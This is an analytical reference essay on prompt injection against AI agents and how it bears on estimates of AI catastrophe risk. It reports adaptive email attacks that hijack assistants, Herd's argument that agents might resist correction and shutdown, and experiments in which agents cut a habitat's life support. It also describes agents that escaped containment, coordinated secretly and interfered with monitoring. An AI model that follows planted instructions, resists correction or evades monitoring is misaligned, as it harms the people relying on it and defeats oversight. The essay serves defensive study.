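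Even so, Anthropic reports steady progress. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result Anthropic had yet seen on a prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card also lists tests with adaptive attackers across several kinds of product, including a live bug bounty, in which the company pays outsiders who find a way in. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the report, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. Anthropic replaces these models quickly, following Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

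Such figures mostly concern attacks that try to get an agent to do something it plainly shouldn't. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an attacker that adapts and whose only lie is about permission. Their target was again an email assistant whose user hadn't authorised any replies, this time running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original emails from their paired set got it to reply in 0.67 per cent of cases. They then had another copy of the same model rewrite the emails, with a third model advising it after each failure. When this attacker could try up to 45 emails on each of 150 scenarios, the success rate rose to 96.7 per cent.

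The attacker's first email succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases, and it rarely needed all 45 attempts. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best emails unchanged to assistants on other models, 63.3 per cent worked on GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Someone could therefore refine an email on a public model and then send it to a firm that uses a different one.

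A defence for Go-playing programs that stopped every known attack was also beaten once somebody trained a new attacker against it. A low attack success rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

The 96.7 per cent figure also has limits. The attacker could read the assistant's system prompt, which a thief usually can't. The harm was one unauthorised reply to a business email, and a model might well be more suspicious of an unauthorised payment. The prompt also told the assistant not to ask the user before sending, and asking would have stopped nearly all of these attacks.

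### An argument that no rule is enough

Many experts doubt that engineers will ever fix prompt injection completely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully solved within the model, because current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. A new architecture might still fix it, for example by giving instructions and data different representations from the start. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a more general reason for pessimism, which would apply even if a model could separate the two perfectly.

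Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, from sharing information to taking any action. In Nissenbaum's theory, the norms of the setting determine whether it is proper to share a piece of information. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. Each norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it may be shared.

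For an invoice, the sender is the supplier, the receiver is whoever owns the bank account, the firm's money is at stake, the action is a payment, and the condition is the manager's approval. An attacker supplies a false value for one of these that would make the payment proper if it were true. He might pose as the supplier or invent the approval. He might instead falsify none of the five and argue that paying now would serve the firm's interests, for instance because a valued partner is about to end the relationship.

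Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then prove a small theorem. Suppose that an assistant has checked everything it can check, and consider two situations that still look exactly alike to it. In one, the manager approved the invoice by phone. In the other, a thief invented the call. The assistant's behaviour can depend only on what it observes, so it pays with the same probability *p* in both. Then

chance of paying the thief + chance of refusing the genuine supplier = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

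Either the chance of paying the thief or the chance of failing the supplier must be at least a half. For example, an assistant that always refuses never pays the thief but always fails the supplier. More intelligence doesn't help, because the assistant has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

The proof is sound but conditional. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair of situations, and that a further check can distinguish the two, for example if the manager answers the phone. Their general conclusion rests on an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts, while each means of checking covers only some of them. They expect pairs that can't be told apart to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

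The two errors also needn't cost the same. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 emails a year that claim approval by phone, and ten of them are false. A fraud costs £5,000, and holding a genuine invoice until someone checks it costs £5. The firm loses £50,000 if the assistant pays every invoice and about £5,000 if it holds them all. At these invented costs, holding is better whenever more than about one claim in a thousand is false. Under the theorem, the assistant must make one kind of error, but the firm can choose the less expensive kind.

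Waiting for confirmation isn't always an option. If a hospital's agent holds back an order for blood until someone confirms it, the delay may do more harm than a fraudster would. Firms also buy agents to avoid delay, and an agent that checks with the manager about everything saves the manager little time.

The theorem does not depend on language. It applies equally to a clerk, conventional payment software and a network trained to pay invoices, since each has to act on claims it can't check. Payment software that consults only its database is at one end of the trade-off, refusing every genuine approval given by phone. The theorem is therefore a reason to give any agent better ways to check claims, but not to prefer a trained objective to a written goal. Supporters of the security view could cite it in their favour.

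One difference with a written goal is that an attacker can also argue with a language agent about what "approved" means. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried attacks that used only arguments about what would be appropriate, with no invented permissions. These rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0 per cent of cases. The researchers treat that figure as a rough indication, because the attacking model sometimes broke its instructions and invented permissions anyway.

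### An agent that resists correction

So far the firm's problem has been an assistant that changes course too easily. Seth Herd, who had earlier argued that the first AGI should simply follow instructions, raises the opposite worry in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He points out that developers currently train models to carry out the last instruction they received. A capable agent whose main goal is its present task has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that task. An agent sent to fetch coffee would fail if it switched to a new order, just as it would if it were shut down. Such an agent would resist both correction and shutdown in order to carry out an instruction its principal had given it.

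Herd's remedy is to add to every order that the agent's main aim is to accept future commands and that the task itself comes second. But such an agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it would then receive no more commands. Herd therefore suggests that the agent's first priority be to shut down if told to, its second to stay open to new instructions, and its third to pursue its latest task. He says this "feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but thinks developers may well try it because models already handle several ranked goals fairly well.

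A reader of Herd's post replied that the hack might be unnecessary, because an agent that does what its principal means would understand every order to include an unspoken "stop if I ask you to". Herd agreed that following instructions perfectly would amount to understanding the principal's values, but he still thinks instructions are easier to get roughly right.

As far as the tests show, current agents don't resist in the way Herd fears. The program supplies the goal afresh at each step, so an agent could resist only by foreseeing the change and preventing the edit. The agents that kept pursuing profit after Menon and colleagues changed their goal appeared to be continuing an old pattern of decisions, with no sign that they were protecting the old goal. That is a milder failure, although it might look the same to the manager who changed the invoice rule.

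Herd's worry becomes serious for more capable agents that plan far ahead and can edit their own files. But his remedy, making acceptance of new commands the agent's highest aim, leaves the agent open to attackers, who then gain most by impersonating the person who gives the commands. Herd acknowledges that stronger training in following instructions would also make a model more likely to follow those of unauthorised users. He lists as open questions how an agent should authenticate its principal, and what it should do if the principal dies or a group gives it conflicting orders.

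Another reader objected that the weaknesses of present models don't show what AGI's will be, since a system able to do research and outwit opponents could find and repair its own flaws. Herd conceded that a more coherent and self-aware system might be much harder to manipulate, but replied that a language model would probably still do its thinking. Greater ability could stop a model from confusing an email with an order, but the theorem implies that it wouldn't help the model tell a true claim from a false one if every available observation fitted both.

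### Checking who speaks

The firm wants the assistant to accept changes from the finance manager and refuse them from everyone else. These demands are compatible because they concern different people. Locking the goal would stop even the manager from changing it, and obeying whoever sounds like the manager would let anyone change it by imitating the manager. The firm needs a way to verify that a change comes from the manager, and it would be unwise to leave that check to the model.

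A fairly ordinary solution for changes to the goal itself is to have the manager log in to a separate page and edit the rule there. Software checks the login and puts the new text in the system prompt, and no email can reach that page. The goal stays as easy to correct as any other setting. Herd's ranked list also becomes safer, because the software can carry out a shutdown order without the agent's cooperation.

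An email can still lead the model to act as if the rule had changed, so the firm needs a second check at payment, with software that refuses any invoice missing from a record of approvals closed to outsiders. With both checks in place, the false phone call fails even if the assistant treats it as true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend a similar division, in which the model reasons about what is appropriate and a separate layer of software verifies the facts.

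Knowing who is speaking doesn't settle what that person may ask for. In another experiment, a user gave the assistant permission to handle one kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something well outside it. A login would not have helped, because the colleague was not an impostor. The experiment used 300 such scenarios in two versions. In one, the assistant had first handled one to ten proper requests from the colleague, and in the other it hadn't.

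| Model | Carried out the improper request, no earlier requests | Same, after proper requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

In both versions, the assistants still carried out more than 90 per cent of proper requests, so the history made them more discerning without making them passive. But an attacker who could shape that history might teach an assistant the wrong limits, much as a thief could exploit drift by sending months of small, genuine invoices.

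An explicit written limit helped more. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised message to an outsider. With no stated limit, GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 per cent and the others' to zero. This is good evidence for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that people can correct an agent by telling it what they want, though nobody in these scenarios tried to talk the assistant out of the limit.

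Software checks work best where the firm can easily list the dangerous actions, such as payments. They are harder to write for an agent that also negotiates prices or decides which supplier to trust, because software cannot look up whether a concession was wise. An agent with a wide range of goals will do many things that no rule anticipates, and in those cases it has only its training to guide it. Checking who gave an instruction therefore closes the weakness and keeps goals easy to correct when the instruction changes the goal or calls for an action that software can verify. The rest of the agent's conduct remains about as exposed as before.

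### When a thief controls the trusted channel

Verification greatly reduces the number of people who can redirect the assistant, but it gives anyone who gets past it far more power over the assistant. If the thief steals the finance manager's password, the software accepts his login and the assistant treats his new rule as a genuine correction. The more corrigible the assistant is, the faster it obeys him. In the Moon habitat, some models that mostly ignored a message from an unverified source shut off life support when the same message came through a channel they had been told to trust.

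The firm can limit the damage by making some changes harder than others. For example, one person could stop payments or tighten the approval rule, but loosening the rule would take two people and a day's delay. A thief with one password could then interrupt the firm's payments but couldn't collect any. This fits Herd's list, which puts shutting down first. It works because stopping an invoice assistant does little harm. The attack on the Moon habitat's agent was to make it stop, so a rule letting anyone halt it would have helped the attacker kill the crew. The firm has to work out for each job which changes are safe to make easy.

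The only other protection is the agent's own unwillingness to obey. If training has given it some values of its own, it might refuse an outrageous order even from a verified principal. Herd expects developers to keep training models to refuse harmful requests, partly as a defence against impostors. But he worries that an agent with several trained aims and a lasting memory may reason about how those aims fit together, remember its conclusions and change in ways its developers can't predict. He discusses a proposal by Max Harms to make corrigibility the agent's single goal, which would remove the conflict between aims and the reason to resist new instructions. But Herd thinks it would not solve the problem of identifying the principal, and an agent with no other goal would have no grounds for refusing a thief who had passed the login.

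An assistant that refuses to empty the firm's account, even on a verified order, protects the firm from a thief with a stolen password. But it will also refuse when the manager really does need to move the money, so she'll need a way to overrule it that the thief doesn't have.

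## How much redirection changes the estimated risk of catastrophe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that written goals cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe about tenfold. That could be true even if assistants paid many false invoices, because firms would lose money but humanity wouldn't lose control of anything important. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of four propositions, so anyone can add redirection to the calculation and see how much the result changes.

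### Raising proposition 2 to 1

Redirection bears most directly on proposition 2, that some AGI systems will meet inputs that cause them to seek power. If the critics are completely right that hostile text will supply such inputs, the probability of this proposition is 1. The table keeps the other values that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed. The rows with redirection and all the recalculations that follow are this reference's own arithmetic.

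| | 1. Safe systems much harder to build | 2. Some meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 3. Humanity loses power | 4. Existential catastrophe | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 9.9% |
| Bolder version | 0.04 | 0.325 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.05% |
| Bolder, with redirection | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.15% |
| Cautious version | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.9% |
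| Cautious, with redirection | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 3.8% |

Redirection triples the bolder estimate and doubles the cautious one, but both stay well below Carlsmith's 10 per cent. Raising proposition 2 to 1 would multiply Carlsmith's own total by only about 1.5, because he already gave it 0.65. People who are more worried than Carlsmith have even less room to raise it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls Carlsmith's overall figure of 5 per cent much too low. A reader who agreed with him and already put proposition 2 at, say, 0.9 could raise the total by at most a ninth.

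A probability of 1 is also generous to the critics. It assumes that redirection is certain to make some agent seek power. If the chance is only one half, and is independent of the other ways an agent could go wrong, proposition 2 in the bolder version becomes

1 − (1 − 0.325) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.66

which is about where Carlsmith had it in the first place.

The table also raises proposition 2 only for agents with written goals. A trained agent that is general enough to take requests from strangers may be just as exposed. If proposition 2 is 1 for both designs, Carlsmith's total rises to 15.2 per cent. The cautious estimate, 3.8 per cent, is then a quarter of Carlsmith's, up from about a fifth, and the bolder one is a hundredth, up from a two-hundredth. Written goals keep their advantage on propositions 1 and 3 and lose only the smaller one on proposition 2. This calculation quantifies the independence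 reply from the 2023 forum exchange.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's summary also leaves out Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, which makes proposition 2 much easier to satisfy. But Carlsmith's 0.4 for proposition 3 is the chance that humanity loses power *given* that the damage has already passed a trillion dollars. A critic who argues that some hijacked agent is bound to grab a little power can't use 0.4 for proposition 3, since most small grabs would go no further. It would take 200 million successful invoice frauds of $5,000 each to reach a trillion dollars.

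### What a net increase would take

For written goals to leave the world worse off than Carlsmith's estimate, the product of the four propositions has to exceed his. Proposition 4 is the same on both sides and drops out. With proposition 2 at 1, the condition is

*p*₁ × *p*₃ > 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.104

where *p*₁ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of propositions 1 and 3 for language agents.

| If proposition 1 is | proposition 3 must exceed |
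|---|---|
| 0.04 (bolder version) | 2.6, which is impossible |
| 0.20 (cautious version) | 0.52 |
| 0.40 (Carlsmith) | 0.26 |

Critics therefore have to show more than that agents are easy to hijack. They also have to show that agents that resist redirection are hard to build, which would raise the probability of proposition 1, or that redirected agents escape detection and keep gaining power, which would raise that of proposition 3. Showing only one of these may not be enough. If proposition 1 returns to 0.4 but proposition 3 stays at the cautious estimate of 0.2, the total is 7.6 per cent. If both return to 0.4, it is 15.2 per cent, about one and a half times Carlsmith's figure.

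### Whether resistant agents are hard to build

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered proposition 1 because designers can tell a language agent what they want. Redirection doesn't refute that. It adds another way for the designers to fail, since they also have to build an agent that keeps to what they told it. Let *h* be the probability that this is much harder than building an agent that can be hijacked, and suppose that it is independent of the difficulty of stating goals. Proposition 1 in the cautious version becomes

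1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − *h*)

The estimate for proposition 1 returns to 0.4 if *h*, the chance that resistance is a hard problem, is 0.25 in the cautious version or 0.375 in the bolder one. Critics can therefore reject the whole reduction without being sure that resistance is a hard problem.

Carlsmith divides the designers' task into giving the system objectives that are safe on some set of inputs and keeping its inputs within that set. Doing less of one requires doing more of the other. A firm that accepts mail from anyone has little control over its agent's inputs, so it depends on the agent behaving well whatever the mail contains.

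The evidence that redirection is hard to prevent is fairly good for present agents. Attackers who could revise their emails got a recent model to exceed its instructions in nearly every scenario. Developers' decisions to release models also count as evidence, because proposition 1 compares safe systems with unsafe ones that are still attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and the threat of a backlash, regulation or liability to make doubtful systems less attractive. With planted text, developers published the failures their tests found and released the models anyway. But the stakes have been low so far, and a developer who would accept some hijacked browsing sessions might not accept a system that could take over a power station.

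On the other side, GPT-6 agents almost never cut life support in the Moon habitat, whereas GPT-5.6 agents did so nearly every time. Ordinary software can also protect an action such as a payment fairly easily. The theorem about indistinguishable situations doesn't support the critics' case, since it applies to every kind of agent. Their case is strongest for agents that do open-ended work, where software can't check most decisions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate is about such agents, so an *h* of 0.25 doesn't seem far-fetched, though nobody has measured it.

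### Whether anyone would stop a redirected agent

If proposition 1 is back at 0.4, the critics' conclusion holds as long as proposition 3 exceeds 0.26, meaning that readable plans reduce the chance of a disaster running out of control by less than about a third. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put the reduction at a half or nine tenths.

The Hugging Face attack suggests that people may be slow to recognize what agents are doing, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message board weeks before anyone understood the agents' actions. Reinterpretation could also delay recognition, since an agent that has accepted a false claim may write a plan that looks proper. Redirection that lasts through saved notes, or spreads through messages, would give the agents more time before anyone acts.

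But all of this is about noticing, and proposition 3 requires far more. OpenAI did eventually stop the agents, and Hugging Face is still operating. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. That is sixteen times his threshold for proposition 2, yet the pandemic came nowhere near ending human control.

Redirected agents may also be easier to catch than the systems Carlsmith fears most. He worries about a system with long-term aims of its own, which might behave well for years because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk. An agent that follows a planted message usually acts on it at once. It has no reason to wait unless the attacker supplies one, and it goes back to its old task when the text is gone. No agent in the experiments with planted text hid a new aim from its principal over time. For proposition 3, then, the critics have good evidence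 that people read the records too late, but very little evidence that a redirected agent could use the delay to gain lasting power.

### Propositions that move together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier propositions are true. Carlsmith warns that people find this hard to imagine, and may treat his premises as less correlated than they are. The problem is worse for the revised estimates, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the probabilities of propositions 1 and 3 for related reasons. Both reductions depend on an agent's written goals and plans being a good guide to what it does. If proposition 1 is true anyway, they probably aren't a good guide, and reading the plans will help less than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped.

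An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that written goals and plans work as advertised, in which case propositions 1 and 3 each have a probability of 0.05. There is a 25 per cent chance that they don't, and then each has a probability of 0.65. The averages are 0.2 and 0.2, exactly as in the cautious version. But the chance that both are true is

0.75 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.1075

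and not 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With proposition 2 at 1, the estimate comes to 10.2 per cent instead of 3.8, slightly above Carlsmith's. Nobody has changed their mind about either proposition taken alone. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that their 0.2 for proposition 3 was already conditional on proposition 1, and formally it was. The question is whether someone who simply halves 0.4 has thought about the world in which written goals have already let everyone down.

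Hijacks could also lower the probabilities of propositions 2 and 3 together. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and hijacks are frequent and embarrassing but usually do little damage. Ten years of stolen payments might make people much more careful by the time agents are powerful enough to be dangerous.

The figures were already uncertain before redirection was added. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for his premises, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. The difference between 1.9 and 3.8 per cent is well within that uncertainty. He also calls his estimates lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen without all of the premises being true. The thresholds are more useful than the totals because they show which disagreements matter, even to someone who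 rejects every number in the table.

### Redirected agents that don't seek power

In the Moon habitat, agents let whole crews die just by switching machines off, without acquiring anything. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which an AI system that runs an electricity grid is supposed to supply two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and may be very harmful, but he doesn't count it as a threat to humanity's future because the system isn't trying to get more computers or to stop people from taking it off the grid. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also treats power-seeking as a separate claim, which needs support beyond the claim that a system is misaligned.

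The usual link between redirection and catastrophe is instrumental convergence, Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any goal. If that is right, a planted goal should lead to power-seeking about as reliably as one produced by bad training. But Carlsmith adds that goals that are soon finished give an agent weaker reasons to gather power, because there is less time to use it. Most planted tasks, such as sending a file or paying an invoice, are over in minutes. He also notes that people who would never devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company would still cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable agent might find power so easy to gain that it would be worth seeking even for a short task.

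The theory behind instrumental convergence is disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to prove that agents with many different goals seek power. If he is right, critics can't just assume that a hijacked agent will grab resources.

The theorems concern goals that nobody chose in order to make an agent seek power, whereas an attacker can plant text that tells the agent to acquire money or computers. The agent may refuse, but the attack doesn't depend on power being useful for most goals.

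The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to a real case. Some of the agents involved broke out of a contained environment, hacked, secretly coordinated with other AI systems, or interfered with monitoring, all of which are on Carlsmith's list of power-seeking behaviour. Messages from other agents helped to draw them in, but most of them seem to have wanted to cheat on a test before they read the messages, so it is hard to say how much of the power-seeking the messages caused.

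Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI system that trades shares to make money and loses money because it was wrong about a price has failed, but it isn't misaligned. An agent that does something terrible because it believed a lie isn't misaligned either. If it caused a catastrophe, that catastrophe wouldn't fit proposition 2 as Carlsmith meant it, even though humans had lost control, which is what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out to estimate. The product therefore leaves out part of the risk from reinterpretation, however high anyone sets the probability of proposition 2.

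### A separate term for hijacking

Catastrophes that someone causes on purpose fall outside the product too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set malicious actors aside, and Carlsmith excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Redirection makes that boundary awkward, because a person who wants a catastrophe could bring it about with somebody else's agent. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues for estimating loss of control and other AGI catastrophes as separate factors, which also keeps the probabilities of all possible futures adding up to 100 per cent. The same can be done here:

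total = *M* + *H*

*M* is the product of the probabilities of the four propositions. *H* is the probability that someone deliberately causes an existential catastrophe by redirecting an agent that belongs to another person or organisation. If a thief plants text only to get money and unintentionally sets off a catastrophe, it counts under *M*. A catastrophe that could count under both counts only under *H*.

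Written goals raise the total only if they add more to *H* than they take from *M*. With proposition 2 at 1, they reduce *M* by 9.9 − 3.8 = 6.1 percentage points in the cautious version and by about 9.7 in the bolder one. The extra hijacking risk would have to be large to exceed even the smaller reduction, since 6.1 points is more than half of the entire misalignment risk in Carlsmith's figures.

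Redirection counts against written goals only to the extent that it adds risk. A terrorist who could do the same harm with his own agent, or by hijacking one with a trained objective, gains nothing from it unless it gives him access he couldn't otherwise get. The invoice assistant can move the firm's money, and similar agents in the future might control laboratory equipment, large amounts of computing power or part of an electricity grid. *H* therefore depends heavily on what people connect their agents to, and on whether software outside the model has to approve the most dangerous actions.

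The estimated risk also depends on how many people would try. Very few want to end civilisation, but a few may be enough if they can try often. If each serious attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success, and the attempts are independent, about 63 attempts give a 6.1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. At one chance in 100,000, it takes more than 6,000. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a failed one would put defenders on guard, and a method that worked on one agent might work at once on every agent running the same model.

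Attack success rates from present tests are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. They measure whether an agent sends a message or leaks a file, and the chance that a hijack ends in an existential catastrophe is far smaller. More relevant evidence would be the success rate against agents that control something dangerous, how long such a hijack lasts before someone notices, and how often trained refusals hold when the planted task openly involves murder. The Moon habitat experiments provide a little evidence on the last of these, and in them attacks succeeded mostly when the agent had been told to trust the channel.

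Another option is to ask forecasters. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment got people with strong forecasting records to put probabilities on his premises and review his report. Forecasters could do the same for *H*, preferably as a single question. Carlsmith notes that people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability, so a long chain of premises tends to lower the final estimate. A forecaster who multiplied the chances that someone tries, that the hijack works, that it lasts and that nobody stops it would probably get a tiny number, partly for that reason.
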